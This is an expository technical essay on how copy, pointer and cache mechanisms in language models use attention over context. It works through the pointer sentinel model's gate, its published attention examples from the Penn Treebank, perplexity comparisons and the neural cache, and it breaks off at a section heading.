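# What the attention of copy and pointer mechanisms shows about how language models use context

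## Copying from context, attention and the hidden state

A copy mechanism is a part of a language model that predicts the next word by selecting a word already in the text. Most copy mechanisms select the word using attention, a computation that gives every earlier position a weight between 0 and 1. Since each weight belongs to a particular word, a researcher can lay the weights over the text to see where the model copied from. How directly the weights show the model's use of context depends on how the copied word reaches the prediction and on what else in the model could have produced it.

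Salesforce's *Teaching Neural Networks to Point to Improve Language Modeling and Translation*, the company's account of its own copying model, contains an example that illustrates most of the difficulties. A news story introduces Fed Chair Janet Yellen. A later sentence begins with "Ms." and the model has to predict the surname. Suppose that two paragraphs, about a hundred words, lie in between, and that the model learned from older news in which Ben Bernanke ran the Federal Reserve and the name Yellen hardly ever appeared.

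### Carrying a name in a hidden state

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, given the words so far. In an illustration from the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a model given "So long and thanks for" assigns "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. Strictly, models predict tokens, which are words or pieces of words, but the difference hardly matters for the surname.

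The loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. The loss on "Yellen" is 6.9 if the model gave it a probability of 0.001, and 0.7 if the model gave it 0.5. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, and lower is better. A model that always spreads its probability evenly over 50 words has a perplexity of 50. In a passage of a hundred words, raising the probability of the surname alone from 0.001 to 0.5 cuts perplexity by about 6 percent. Slightly better guesses at every "the" and "of" could produce the same cut, so a gain in perplexity is weak evidence that a copy mechanism is copying names.

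The probabilities come from a softmax. The model computes a score $z_w$ for each word $w$ in its vocabulary, takes the exponential of each score and divides by the total:

$$p(w) = \frac{e^{z_w}}{\sum_{v} e^{z_v}}$$

Softmax turns scores of 2, 1 and 0 into 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The results always add up to 1, so one entry can rise only if others fall. Attention applies the same function to scores for positions in the text instead of words in the vocabulary.

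In a recurrent neural network, the scores depend on a hidden state, a vector that the network updates at each token using the previous state and the new input. A simple version is $h_t = \tanh(U h_{t-1} + W e_t)$, where $e_t$ is the vector for the current token and $U$ and $W$ are learned matrices. The network reads "Yellen" once. After that, the name can affect the scores only through $h$, which the network has overwritten about a hundred times by the time it reads "Ms."

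Training a network to preserve such a trace is hard. The error signal from a wrong surname has to travel back through all those updates to reach the step where the name came in, and Jurafsky and Martin explain that the repeated multiplications along the way often drive it to zero, the "vanishing gradients" problem. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, eases this with a second vector, the context $c_t$:

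$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot n_t$$

Here $n_t$ is candidate new content, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and $f_t$ and $i_t$ are lists of numbers between 0 and 1 that the network recomputes at every token. An entry of $f_t$ near 1 keeps an old value, and an entry near 0 erases it. A third list determines how much of the context passes into the hidden state. These lists are usually called "gates", but in copying models "gate" also refers to a single number that divides the prediction between two sources.

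The hidden state has far more room than one surname needs. Merity, Xiong and colleagues (2016), in *Pointer Sentinel Mixture Models*, motivated their copying model with nearly this case, a person whose name the model needs two paragraphs after the introduction, and blamed limited capacity together with vanishing gradients. Capacity does limit copying. Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, proved that a model whose state holds fewer than $L \log D - 1$ bits will fail more than half the time to copy random strings of $L$ tokens from a vocabulary of $D$. But they estimate that a state of 1,000 ordinary 32-bit numbers has room for at least 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000.

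Learning to use the hidden state's capacity seems to be a larger obstacle than the capacity itself. The biggest LSTM that Jelassi and colleagues managed to train, with about 40 million parameters, did not learn to copy random strings of 300 letters, although LSTMs did learn to copy shorter ones. When they trained an LSTM on strings of up to 50 tokens, its accuracy fell to zero almost as soon as the test strings exceeded that length. Copying the surname is easier in that it is only one word, but nothing at its first mention marks it as the word that will matter later, which makes the task harder.

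Measurements on ordinary text are consistent with this. *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away* (Khandelwal, He and colleagues, 2018) found that an LSTM language model benefits from about 200 tokens of context on average, and from more when the next word is infrequent. Shuffling the words beyond the most recent 50 tokens did not affect the loss, but replacing them with random text increased it. The paper concluded that the LSTM keeps only rough information about the topic from that far back. In the story about the Fed, such information might make the names of central bankers in general more likely, including Bernanke's.

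### Attention that blends and attention that points

Attention gives the model a path to earlier positions that does not run through a hundred updates. In the standard formulation by Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer, the current position supplies a vector called the query, and each position that the model may consult supplies two more, a key and a value. The dot product of the query with a key measures how well they match. A softmax over the matches gives the attention weights $a_i$, and the output is the average of the values under those weights:

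$$a_i = \mathrm{softmax}_i\left(\frac{q \cdot k_i}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad \text{output} = \sum_i a_i v_i$$

Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of entries in each key, keeps the scores from growing with $d$. At "Ms.", a well-trained query might give "Yellen" a weight of 0.8 and "Janet" 0.1, with the remaining 0.1 spread over the other words. Keys and values usually come from hidden states, so the vectors at "Yellen" also contain some information about the words before it.

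This is soft attention, which outputs a weighted average of vectors that later layers still have to turn into a word. *Text Understanding with the Attention Sum Reader Network* (Kadlec, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) gives an example of how this can go wrong. A text reports UFO sightings in January and in March, and the question asks for a month in which someone saw a UFO. Both months fit, so attention may weight them equally. The average of their vectors then lies between them, and the nearest word may be "February", which the text never mentions. Kadlec and colleagues checked this with Word2Vec, a widely used set of word vectors, and found that "February" was the closest word.

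A pointer leaves out the blending and uses the attention weights themselves as its output. Vinyals, Fortunato and Jaitly (2015), in *Pointer Networks*, came to this idea while training an LSTM to find the convex hull of a set of points, meaning the points that form its outer boundary. Every correct answer in this task is a list of items from the input. After adding soft attention, they inspected the weights and noticed that the largest ones already fell on the right input points, which led them to use the weights as the output. With 50 points, the plain LSTM got the hull exactly right in 1.9 percent of cases, the LSTM with soft attention in 38.9 percent and the pointer network in 72.6 percent.

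Words in a text repeat, which points in a plane do not. Kadlec and colleagues therefore added up the weights of all the positions $i$ at which a word occurs:

$$p_{\text{copy}}(w) = \sum_{i:\, x_i = w} a_i$$

This is the copy distribution. In the UFO example it can give January and March half each, and it gives February zero.

Using attention as a pointer also changes what its weights mean. *A Structural Model for Contextual Code Changes* (2020) describes soft attention and pointing as almost the same in implementation but different in principle. Soft attention weights feed a later prediction, so they are usually neither correct nor incorrect, whereas every pointing step has a label to match. If a pointer puts a weight of 0.8 on "Yellen", the probability of copying "Yellen" is 0.8, and no later layer can change it.

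### Mixing the two distributions

A pointer cannot produce a word that is absent from the text. Kadlec and colleagues could accept that, since their questions always had an answer in the document. A language model cannot, because ordinary prose keeps bringing in new words. The usual remedy is to keep the softmax over the vocabulary, which works from the hidden state, and to mix its distribution with the copy distribution:

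$$p(w) = g \, p_{\text{vocab}}(w) + (1-g) \, p_{\text{copy}}(w)$$

The gate $g$ ranges from 0, where the model only copies, to 1, where it uses only the vocabulary distribution. Models differ in how they compute $g$. Merity and colleagues derive it from an extra entry in the attention, called the sentinel.

Suppose the vocabulary distribution gives "Bernanke" a probability of 0.2 and "Yellen" 0.001, while the copy distribution gives "Yellen" 0.8 and "Bernanke", who is not in the story, 0. With a gate of 0.3, "Yellen" has a final probability of 0.56 and "Bernanke" 0.06. If the gate rises to 0.7, favouring the vocabulary, "Yellen" drops to 0.24 and "Bernanke" rises to 0.14. "Yellen" is still more likely, and more than 99 percent of its probability comes from copying.

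### What a reader can ask of an attention picture

An attention plot for such a model shows the recent words, each shaded by its attention weight, with the gate value beside them. For the story about the Fed, it would show about a hundred words, nearly all pale, with "Yellen" shaded dark and a low gate value. A reader might want to learn from it which word the pointer supplied, which occurrence of that word it used, whether the prediction came from copying or from the hidden state, and why that position matched the query.

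The word that the copy mechanism favors is the easiest thing to identify from the shading, because the shading shows the attention weight at each position, and a word's copy probability is the sum of the weights at all its occurrences. A word that appears five times with a weight of 0.1 each time totals 0.5, so it has a higher copy probability than a word that appears once with a weight of 0.3, although the single occurrence looks darker.

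Pointer weights are harder to interpret when a word occurs more than once. Merity and colleagues imagine an article that names Obama in two sentences, first about a discussion of the economy and later about a flight to Prague. Asked who made the flight, a person would cite the second sentence. But the training label specifies only the word, and the loss depends on the total weight across its occurrences, so the model can put all of that weight on the first "Obama" without increasing the loss. They count this as an advantage, since training never forces the pointer towards the wrong occurrence. A darker shade on one "Yellen" than on another therefore shows that the model gave it more weight, but training gave the model no direct reason to prefer the occurrence that a human reader would call the source.

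Whether copying or the hidden state produced the prediction looks like a matter of reading the gate, and the arithmetic above shows why it isn't quite. The share of a word's probability that came from copying is

$$\frac{(1-g)\, p_{\text{copy}}(w)}{p(w)}$$

which requires the vocabulary probability of that word, a number that the strip does not include. For a rare surname the omission is harmless. For a common word that both distributions favour, the gate alone can mislead. There is a further complication in recurrent models, where the query itself comes from the hidden state. Even when the pointer supplies the whole of "Yellen", the hidden state determined that the model should look for a woman's surname at all.

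The picture does not show why the position matched. The weight on "Yellen" could be high because the word follows a woman's first name, because it is the most recent surname, or because it was the subject of an earlier sentence. All three would produce the same dark patch, so distinguishing them requires changing the text, for instance by replacing "Janet" with "John" or inserting another surname nearer to "Ms.".

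Jelassi and colleagues ran a test of this sort on transformers they had trained to copy random strings. They suspected that the models looked for the earlier place where the last few tokens occurred, then output the token that came next there. If so, a string that contains the same run of tokens twice should cause errors, because the last few tokens could match more than one place. Copying did fail once the repeated run was long enough.

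Ablation means altering or removing part of the input or the model to measure what that part contributed. It is the usual check on attention pictures because it tests what the prediction depended on. In its simplest form, researchers delete or replace words in the context, run the trained model again and compare the losses. Khandelwal and colleagues point out that their model had never trained on damaged text, so the losses they measured are upper bounds, and part of any increase may come from the input being unusual. On one corpus of news text, dropping the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs more than five tokens back raised perplexity by about 65 percent. As a control, they dropped the same number of words at random, which raised it by 17 percent. The comparison is needed to tell how much of the 65 percent increase was due to the kind of word removed.

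In a copying model, deleting every "Yellen" from the story removes the name from both the pointer and the LSTM, so a jump in the loss doesn't show which one mattered. If we instead block the pointer from those positions but still give the LSTM the full text, any probability left on "Yellen" must come from the hidden state.

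## The pointer sentinel model of 2016 and its attention pictures

Merity and colleagues never blocked their pointer in this way, but their model combines the pointer with an LSTM so simply that anyone with the numbers for a prediction can work out how much of it the pointer supplied. The LSTM has two layers, each with 650 numbers in its hidden state. The pointer covers the last 100 words and adds about 0.4 million parameters to the LSTM's 20 million.

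### From the query to the prediction

Take the moment when the LSTM has just read "Ms." and has to predict the surname. The hidden state $h$ of its top layer goes into the softmax over the vocabulary, as in any LSTM language model. The model also passes $h$ through one extra layer, with a learned matrix $W$ and a learned vector $b$, to make the query:

$$q = \tanh(W h + b)$$

It then takes the dot product of the query with the hidden state that the LSTM had at each of the last 100 positions:

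$$z_i = q \cdot h_i$$

The extra layer is there because the window includes the current position. Without it, the model would take the dot product of $h$ with itself, which is the squared length of $h$, so the pointer would be strongly biased towards repeating the most recent word.

The LSTM also used each $h_i$ to predict the word at position $i+1$, so the same hidden state had to be useful both for predicting the next word and for matching later queries.

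Next comes the sentinel, a vector $s$ that the model learns in training and that stays the same at every step. (Programmers use the term for a value at the end of a list that guarantees a search will stop.) The query scores the sentinel exactly as it scores the words, and all 101 scores go into one softmax:

$$a = \mathrm{softmax}\left([z_1, \ldots, z_{100},\; q \cdot s]\right)$$

The sentinel's share of the attention is the gate $g$, so a high gate favours the vocabulary distribution.

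The 100 word positions are left with a total weight of $1-g$. To turn their weights into a proper copy distribution, Merity and colleagues divide by $1-g$. The mixing formula then multiplies by $1-g$ again, and the two steps cancel:

$$p(w) = g\, p_{\text{vocab}}(w) + \sum_{i:\, x_i = w} a_i$$

Each attention weight on a word adds exactly that amount to the word's final probability, whatever the rest of the model does. For example, a weight of 0.3 on "Yellen" adds 0.3 to the probability of "Yellen".

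A made-up example shows how to measure the contributions of the pointer and the vocabulary to a prediction. Suppose that the gate is 0.6, the vocabulary distribution gives "Yellen" 0.2, and the pointer puts 0.3 on an earlier "Yellen" and the remaining 0.1 on other words. The final probability of "Yellen" is $0.6 \times 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.42$. The pointer supplied 0.3 of that, or 71 percent, even though the gate gave more weight to the vocabulary.

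Someone who knows the weights and the gate but not the vocabulary probability can still calculate a lower bound on this share. No probability exceeds 1, so the vocabulary distribution contributes at most $g$. If the weights on a word add up to $A$, the pointer's share is at least $A/(A+g)$, which is a third in the example.

This share measures how much of the probability came from the pointer, which differs from how much would be lost without it. If we switch the pointer off by setting the gate to 1, the probability of "Yellen" falls from 0.42 to 0.2, a loss of about half rather than 71 percent. The pointer can even supply part of a word's probability while lowering the total. If the vocabulary distribution had given "Yellen" 0.9, the mixture would give it 0.84, with 36 percent of that from the pointer, and switching the pointer off would raise the probability to 0.9.

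### Why a low gate need not mean a confident copy

Written out, the gate is

$$g = \frac{e^{q \cdot s}}{e^{q \cdot s} + \sum_i e^{z_i}}$$

The sentinel's score depends only on the query. The words in the window affect the gate by taking attention weight away from the sentinel, and a hundred words with low scores can take as much as one word with a high score.

Suppose all 100 positions score 0 and the sentinel scores 3. Since $e^3$ is about 20, the gate is 20/120, or 0.17. A reader who saw only the gate would conclude that the model was copying, even though nothing in the window matched the query. Each position has a weight of 0.008, so the copy distribution reflects only how often each word occurred. If "the" occurred six times, its total weight is 0.05.

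If one position scores 6 while everything else stays the same, that position takes 0.77 of the attention and the gate drops to 0.04. This is close to the earlier gate of 0.17, when attention was spread evenly over the window, but the largest attention weight shows that the model is now definitely copying one word. The gate also depends on the number of words in the window. With only ten words, all scoring zero, a sentinel score of 3 would give a gate of 0.67.

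Merity and colleagues wanted the window to influence the gate. They contrast their design with an earlier pointer model by Gülçehre and colleagues, in which a separate network chose between the sources without using the pointer's output. In a language model, such a network would have to rely on the hidden state to track which words are still in the window and which are about to leave it. Merity and colleagues considered this far beyond what a fixed-size vector can do. With the sentinel, the hidden state doesn't need to track this, because a word that has left the window is no longer scored against the sentinel.

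The argument is plausible, but they did not test it. In the first version of their paper, they called the competition between the two sources crucial to the best model, but the version published in 2017 omits this remark. Neither version reports results for a gate computed from the hidden state alone.

Later comparisons suggest that the choice makes little difference, at least in transformers. In *Revisiting the Architectures like Pointer Networks*, Chang, Yao and colleagues (2023) added both kinds of pointer to GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 transformer. On Wikipedia text, the smaller GPT-2's perplexity fell from 24.28 to 23.79 with the pointer sentinel and to 23.70 with a news summariser's pointer, which has its own gate. The medium-sized model reached 19.95 with either pointer. However, transformers can access the window through their own attention layers, so the record-keeping that worried Merity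 and colleagues is much less of a problem for them.

*Copy-Paste Language Models* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) splits the gate in two. Its transformers have an extra vocabulary entry that means "copy", and that entry's probability $c$ opens the pointer before the model computes any copy attention. A learned "sink" in the pointer's attention can then return the prediction to the vocabulary by taking a share $s$ of the weight, which leaves the pointer with $c(1-s)$ of the mixture. Unlike the 2016 gate, $c$ and $s$ distinguish a model that never opened the pointer from one that opened it but gave most of the weight to the sink because no token was suitable to copy.

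### What the training loss rewards

Merity and colleagues train the model on the usual loss, $-\log p(w)$ for the correct word $w$. They also give a loss for the pointer itself:

$$-\log\Big(g + \sum_{i:\, x_i = w} a_i\Big)$$

They do not specify how they combine the two. Because all the weights add up to 1, the expression in brackets equals 1 minus the weight on wrong words. The pointer loss is therefore zero when the pointer puts no weight on wrong words, whether the weight goes to the right word or to the sentinel. When the right word is absent from the window, only weight on the sentinel lowers the loss. In the example with 100 zeros, the loss would be $-\log 0.17$, or about 1.8.

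Both losses use only the sum of the weights over all occurrences of the word, so neither depends on which "Obama" the pointer picks.

That does not make training neutral between the occurrences once one of them leads. If $p$ is the final probability of the correct word, differentiating $\log p$ gives the direction in which training pushes each score. For a position that holds the correct word, the push is

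$$\frac{\partial \log p}{\partial z_i} = a_i\, \frac{1-p}{p}$$

which is proportional to the weight that the position already has. An occurrence with a weight of 0.2 gets twice the upward push of one with 0.1. An early lead therefore tends to grow, although all positions share the same parameters and the scores cannot move independently. The lead may have come from nothing more than recency or a similar preceding word. (The paper does not include this derivation, which follows from its formulas.)

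For the sentinel, the corresponding push is

$$\frac{\partial \log p}{\partial (q \cdot s)} = g\, \frac{p_{\text{vocab}}(w)-p}{p}$$

so the main loss raises the sentinel's score only when the vocabulary distribution alone would have done better than the mixture. In the "Yellen" example it would have done worse, 0.2 against 0.42, so training would lower the sentinel's score. The formula contains nothing about how rare the word is. Whenever the window offers a surer route to the right word, training moves weight away from the hidden state, for "billion" as much as for "Yellen".

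### Eight predictions from the Penn Treebank

The published pictures use text from the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of *Wall Street Journal* text with about 930,000 words for training. The version that language modellers use puts all words in lower case, replaces every number with the letter N, and keeps only the 10,000 most frequent words. A single placeholder replaces the rest, which make up 4.8 percent of the text. The pointer can copy this placeholder but not the name it replaced. The names in the pictures are therefore rare names in the vocabulary, and no picture shows the model copying a name that was new to it.

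Merity and colleagues looked at predictions on the validation set of about 74,000 words, concentrating on those where the gate mainly favoured the pointer. They published eight predictions, and the 2017 version of the paper includes the gate value for each.

| Word to predict | Gate | Where the pointer put its weight |
|---|---|---|
| retailers | 0.81 | "retailers", "investments", "chains", "institutions" |
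| mortality | 0.59 | "mortality", "rates" |
| said | 0.55 | "said" |
| billion | 0.44 | a recent "billion" |
| noriega | 0.12 | "douglas", 97 words back |
| iverson | 0.03 | "iverson", 45 words back |
| rosenthal | 0.00 | "rosenthal", 65 words back |
| integrated | 0.00 | "integrated" and the placeholder |

In the "retailers" example, the text reads "a good one especially for those", and the pointer spreads its weight over several plural nouns from the business story that would all fit. Merity and colleagues comment that the gate still mostly favours the LSTM. That is true of the prediction as a whole but may be false of the word "retailers". The pointer distributes 0.19 of the total probability. If half of that went to "retailers" and the vocabulary distribution gave the word 0.01, the pointer would have supplied 92 percent of the word's probability. The published picture does not include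 the vocabulary probability, so the pointer's actual share is unknown.

In the "mortality" example, the model must predict the word after "overall u.s." in a sentence about a National Cancer Institute projection. The pointer favours "mortality" and "rates", and Merity and colleagues note that either would fit. The gate of 0.59 gives more weight to the vocabulary distribution, but that distribution also draws on the context, because "cancer" is only a few words back, well within the reach of an LSTM, and influences it through the hidden state. A high gate therefore shows that copying was not the main source of the prediction, but not how much the model used the earlier text.

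In one example, the text ends in "he" after a quotation, and the pointer selects an earlier "said". If nearly all of the pointer's 0.45 weight went to that word, the pointer supplied at least 45 percent of the final probability of "said", and more if the vocabulary distribution was spread over other words. Merity and colleagues were surprised that the model used the pointer for such a common word. The LSTM presumably gave "said" a high probability anyway, so switching the pointer off might have changed little.

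In the "billion" example, the text says the government has had to pump in "$ N", and the model must predict the next word. The pointer goes to a recent "billion" in a very similar phrase, and the gate of 0.44 gives the pointer slightly more than half of the prediction. Any model of financial news will learn that a word like "million" or "billion" follows a dollar sign and a number. But the preprocessing has removed the number itself, so the scale of earlier sums in the story is one of the few clues to which word it will be.

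Only one of the eight pictures shows a wrong prediction. The passage describes a ghost "dressed like gen.", and the next word is "noriega", but the pointer attends to "gen. douglas", 97 words earlier. Merity and colleagues remark that a person with only this context would have guessed Douglas too. The gate gave the vocabulary distribution a weight of just 0.12. If "noriega" was nowhere in the window, its probability was therefore at most 0.12, and a vocabulary probability of 0.3 would have shrunk to 0.036. The attention in this picture looks as well directed as in the other seven.

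"Pointer Sentinel Mixture Models" also uses the picture to defend its gate, arguing that "douglas" was about to leave the window and that an LSTM could hardly have kept count over almost 100 steps. Most language models of the time propagated errors back through only 35 steps. The picture shows that the pointer can reach much further than that, but it can't show that another kind of gate would have failed.

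After "mr.", the pointer supplies 97 percent of the prediction and points to the name "Iverson" 45 words back. Merity and colleagues conclude that it has learned to point to the last name of the most recently named entity. The prediction fits that rule, but it would fit equally well if the pointer picked the most recent surname of any kind, or the most recent word that had followed a title. They did not alter the text to distinguish between these rules.

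In the Rosenthal picture, the gate rounds to zero, and the pointer selects only the surname from "bruce rosenthal", 65 words back. Together with the Noriega picture, this shows a little more about the matching. "Douglas" followed the same title as the missing word, but "rosenthal" followed a first name, so the pointer can match a word without an identical preceding word. This is consistent with a hidden state that marks surnames. Merity and colleagues describe the pointer as identifying Rosenthal as the speaker, but the weights alone cannot confirm that.

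**Integrated** is a company name that lower-casing has made indistinguishable from the adjective. After a phrase about composite trading on the stock exchange, the pointer supplies almost the whole prediction. "Integrated" occurs several times in the window, and it is hard to tell from their relative shades which occurrence is the source. Some of the weight goes to the placeholder, which stands for thousands of different words, so that weight can't be matched to a particular word.

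### Rare names and common words

The model used the pointer heavily for names, as Merity and colleagues expected. "Rosenthal" occurs three times in the training text, "Iverson" seven times, "Honeywell" eight and "Seidman" 23. With so few examples, the LSTM can hardly learn when to predict these names. "Integrated" occurs 41 times, but that count includes ordinary phrases such as "integrated circuits".

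The Salesforce researchers were surprised by how much the model also used its pointer to predict common words. These included "said", "billion", and units of measurement, such as "tons" in sentences where a quantity rises from one number of tons to another. The researchers singled out the units as one of the most interesting results. The result is less surprising given the loss, because training favours whichever source gives the correct word the higher probability, and common words are usually available to copy. Godey and Artzi found that about 60 percent of the tokens in a large collection of web text had already occurred within their 4,000-token context.

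Eight selected pictures cannot show how often this happens. Kawakami, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *Learning to Create and Reuse Words in Open-Vocabulary Neural Language Modeling*, came closer to an answer with a related model. They used the formula above to calculate the share of each prediction that came from copying, then averaged it for each word over a whole test set of Wikipedia articles. They left out the first occurrence of each word, which the model could not have copied.

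Values were high for names such as "Lesnar" (0.99) and "Gore" (0.98), but also for "the" (0.99) and "of" (0.95). The model almost never copied numbers such as "300" or "770", even when they were available. "Jersey" averaged only 0.01, presumably because "New" usually makes it easy to predict.

The figures may not carry over to the pointer sentinel model, because the model by Kawakami and colleagues spells a word letter by letter when it doesn't copy it, and its store of recent words holds each word only once. Still, the averages make it unlikely that "said" and "billion" were accidents of which examples were chosen. They also show why heavy copying is poor evidence that a model needed the context, since almost any model knows the word "the" without looking back.

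### What the gain in perplexity measures

In 2016 the pointer sentinel model set a record on the Penn Treebank with a test perplexity of 70.9, compared with 80.6 for the same LSTM without the pointer. On WikiText-2, a new collection of about two million words from Wikipedia with a vocabulary of 33,000, the pointer lowered perplexity from 100.9 to 80.8. One would expect this larger gain because WikiText-2 has more rare words, but Merity and colleagues published no attention pictures for it.

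These numbers are now of historical interest. The LSTM in the comparison was not strong, and an existing LSTM of the same size outperformed it on both collections, with 79.7 and 96.3. In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017) carefully tuned a standard LSTM without a pointer and reached 58.3 on the Penn Treebank and 65.9 on WikiText-2. *Regularizing and Optimizing LSTM Language Models* (2017), also with Merity as first author, reached 57.3 and 65.8.

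Pointing still helped as the LSTMs improved. A neural cache, which copies from recent text without any training of its own, lowered the 2017 results to 52.8 and 52.0. On the Penn Treebank, *Improving Neural Language Models with a Continuous Cache* (2016) had already reported about the same improvement over its own LSTM as the trained pointer achieved.

The trained pointer itself did less well when others rebuilt it on a better LSTM. Li, Povey and Khudanpur (2020), in *Neural Language Modeling With Implicit Cache Pointers*, measured the following test perplexities:

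| | Penn Treebank, LSTM alone | Penn Treebank, with pointer | WikiText-2, LSTM alone | WikiText-2, with pointer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merity and colleagues | 80.6 | 70.9 | 100.9 | 80.8 |
| Li and colleagues | 71.9 | 71.6 | 84.8 | 82.8 |

The gain on the Penn Treebank shrank from 9.7 points to 0.3. Melis and colleagues found that retraining one model with different random starting values changes its perplexity there by about 0.4, so a difference of 0.3 may be due to chance.

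Li and colleagues attribute the gap between the two pointer models mainly to a difference in training. Merity and colleagues moved through the text one word at a time and propagated the error for each word back through the full 100 steps. Li and colleagues used the common method of cutting the text into blocks. This takes much less computation, but a word has on average only half a block of history behind it, so the pointer gets less training in copying distant words.

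But the pointer models differ by only 0.7 points on the Penn Treebank, while the plain LSTMs differ by 8.7, so the pointer's gain must have shrunk mostly because the baseline improved. One likely reason for the better baseline is that Li and colleagues use a single table of word vectors for input and output, whereas the parameter count of the 2016 model implies two separate tables. In experiments by Melis and colleagues, separating the tables made results about 6 points worse. *Regularizing and Optimizing LSTM Language Models* raises the possibility that the benefits of sharing the table and adding a pointer partly overlap.

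Merity and colleagues also sorted the words of the Penn Treebank by frequency, divided them into ten groups of equal size and calculated the average improvement in each group between their models without and with the pointer. There were gains on frequent words, and the gains grew as the words became rarer. This fits the idea that the pointer copies rare names, and it is better evidence than the pictures because it does not depend on selected examples. But they trained the two models separately, so the gains reflect everything the pointer changed, including its effect on the LSTM.

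"Pointer Sentinel Mixture Models" acknowledges this and offers two explanations for the frequent words. The pointer may select the word directly, or pointer training may have improved the recurrent network itself. The second could happen because the score of a position is $q \cdot h_i$, so when the model gets "Yellen" wrong, the error reaches the hidden state at the earlier "Yellen" in a single step instead of a hundred. The LSTM can then learn to form better hidden states, and since the same hidden states feed the vocabulary distribution, predictions that involve no copying could improve too.

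One could test this by fixing the gate at 1 in the trained model and measuring the perplexity of the vocabulary distribution alone. A result below 80.6 would mean that the LSTM had improved. A higher result would be harder to interpret, because an LSTM trained with a pointer may never have learned to predict the words that the pointer handles. Merity and colleagues do not report this measurement.

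Chang and colleagues found evidence for another source of the gain. A language model normally compares one output vector with a fixed vector for each word in the vocabulary. If the next word could be either "king" or "woman", the best output vector lies between their vectors. The vectors for "queen" and "man" may also lie there, in which case the model gives those words too much probability. This limit is called the softmax bottleneck. A pointer avoids it by scoring the words in the context separately.

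To test whether the pointer's attention mattered, Chang and colleagues built a version without it. This version uses one output vector for words that occur in the context and another for all other words, without drawing on earlier hidden states. It lowered GPT-2's perplexity on Wikipedia from 24.08 to 23.56, and the pointer sentinel lowered it to 23.53, so almost all of the gain was possible without the pointer's attention.

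The pointer might matter more in an LSTM, because it provides a path to distant words, and GPT-2 already has such a path. Yet Li and colleagues got a similar result with LSTMs. They gave the output layer 100 extra entries, each meaning "repeat the word at this distance", and computed their scores directly from the current hidden state. To each of these scores they added another, computed when the LSTM reads the word, for how likely that word is to come up again. The model doesn't compare queries with keys. It reached perplexities of 67.8 on the Penn Treebank and 74.3 on WikiText-2, much better than their pointer sentinel model. An LSTM can evidently benefit from repeating recent words without the kind of matching that the attention pictures show.

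Godey and Artzi's results with transformers of 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters support the suspicion that pointer training improves the rest of the network. Adding the copying component lowered the loss even on tokens for which the model gave the "copy" entry almost no probability, where copying cannot explain the improvement. Godey and Artzi trace most of the benefit to how the error signal reaches the network. An ordinary output layer compresses a signal with one number for every word in the vocabulary into a much smaller vector, and the copying component gives the signal a second, less compressed route.

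## The neural cache, checked by deleting words from the context

Merity and colleagues trained their pointer and LSTM together, so it is hard to separate what the pointer copied from how training with it changed the LSTM. The neural cache avoids this problem because researchers add it to a trained LSTM without changing the LSTM. Any difference between the predictions with and without the cache is therefore due to the cache.

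### How the cache finds a word

Edouard Grave, Armand Joulin and Nicolas Usunier of Facebook AI Research described the neural cache in *Improving Neural Language Models with a Continuous Cache*. At every step, the cache stores a pair: the LSTM's hidden state $h_i$ and the word $x_{i+1}$ that came next. To predict a new word, it takes the dot product of the current hidden state $h_t$ with each stored state and turns the results into attention weights:

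$$a_i = \frac{e^{\theta\, h_t \cdot h_i}}{\sum_j e^{\theta\, h_t \cdot h_j}}$$

The weight $a_i$ belongs to the word $x_{i+1}$. As usual, the model adds up the weights for each word and mixes the resulting copy distribution with the vocabulary distribution, but the gate is fixed at $1-\lambda$. The cache has no parameters to train. Grave and colleagues chose its only two settings, $\theta$ for the sharpness of the attention and $\lambda$ for the share of the cache, by trying values on validation text.

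The cache's lookup probably works without training of its own because the LSTM's output layer already scores each word by the dot product of $h_t$ with a learned vector for that word. Training moves each hidden state towards the vector of the word that came next, so two states that preceded the same word tend to point in similar directions. The stored state can then be used in place of the word's own vector. This helps most with rare names, whose vectors the LSTM has had few chances to learn.

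Caches are older than neural language models. Around 1990, Kuhn and De Mori built word caches for speech recognition that raised the probability of every recently used word. Such caches rely on words coming in bursts. "Tiger" makes up 2.8 percent of the words in Wikipedia's article on tigers, about 750 times its share of Wikipedia as a whole (0.0037 percent). If $\theta$ is 0, the neural cache gives every position the same weight and becomes a plain word cache. In the story about the Fed, a word cache would make "Yellen" more likely at every point, even after "the". The neural cache makes it more likely mainly where the LSTM's state is similar to its state just before an earlier "Yellen".

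Roughly half of the neural cache's improvement on WikiText-2 does not require matching hidden states. *Information-Weighted Neural Cache Language Models for ASR* (Verwimp, Pelemans and colleagues, 2018), a paper on speech recognition, compared it with a word cache that favoured recent words. With room for 2,000 words, the word cache lowered test perplexity from 98.1 to 83.8, and the neural cache lowered it to 69.6. With room for 100 words, perplexity was 97.6 for the LSTM alone, 87.9 with the word cache and 81.1 with the neural cache. On *Wall Street Journal* text, with LSTMs trained on single sentences, the neural cache was not consistently better than the word cache.

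### The state before the word and the state after it

Pictures of the neural cache and the pointer sentinel model look alike, with recent words shaded by weight, but the keys used to compute those weights differ by one position. The pointer scores "Yellen" using the LSTM's hidden state after reading "Yellen", while the cache uses the state from one word earlier, when the LSTM had read only as far as "Janet".

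A dark word in the pointer's picture therefore means that a state containing that word matches a query the model learned to compute. In the cache's picture, it means that the LSTM's predictions just before that word resemble its predictions now. The cache's key contains no information about which word followed. Grave and colleagues say this is why their method needs no training, whereas the pointer has to learn a transformation from the state before a word to the state after it.

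Verwimp and colleagues found that, in a Wikipedia article about the Chinese poet Du Fu, the neural cache gave "Fu" a much higher probability than the word cache did when the LSTM had just read "Du". This case is easy because the earlier occurrences of "Fu" also followed "Du". A financial story that contains both "$ N million" and "$ N billion" is harder, because the states before "million" and "billion" may be almost the same, which would give the cache little basis for choosing between them. The pointer's keys do differ, because they are taken after the word is read.

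The offset also matters when drawing the picture. Shading the position where the LSTM computed the matching state, rather than the word stored with that state, darkens "Du" instead of "Fu".

### Sharpness is a setting

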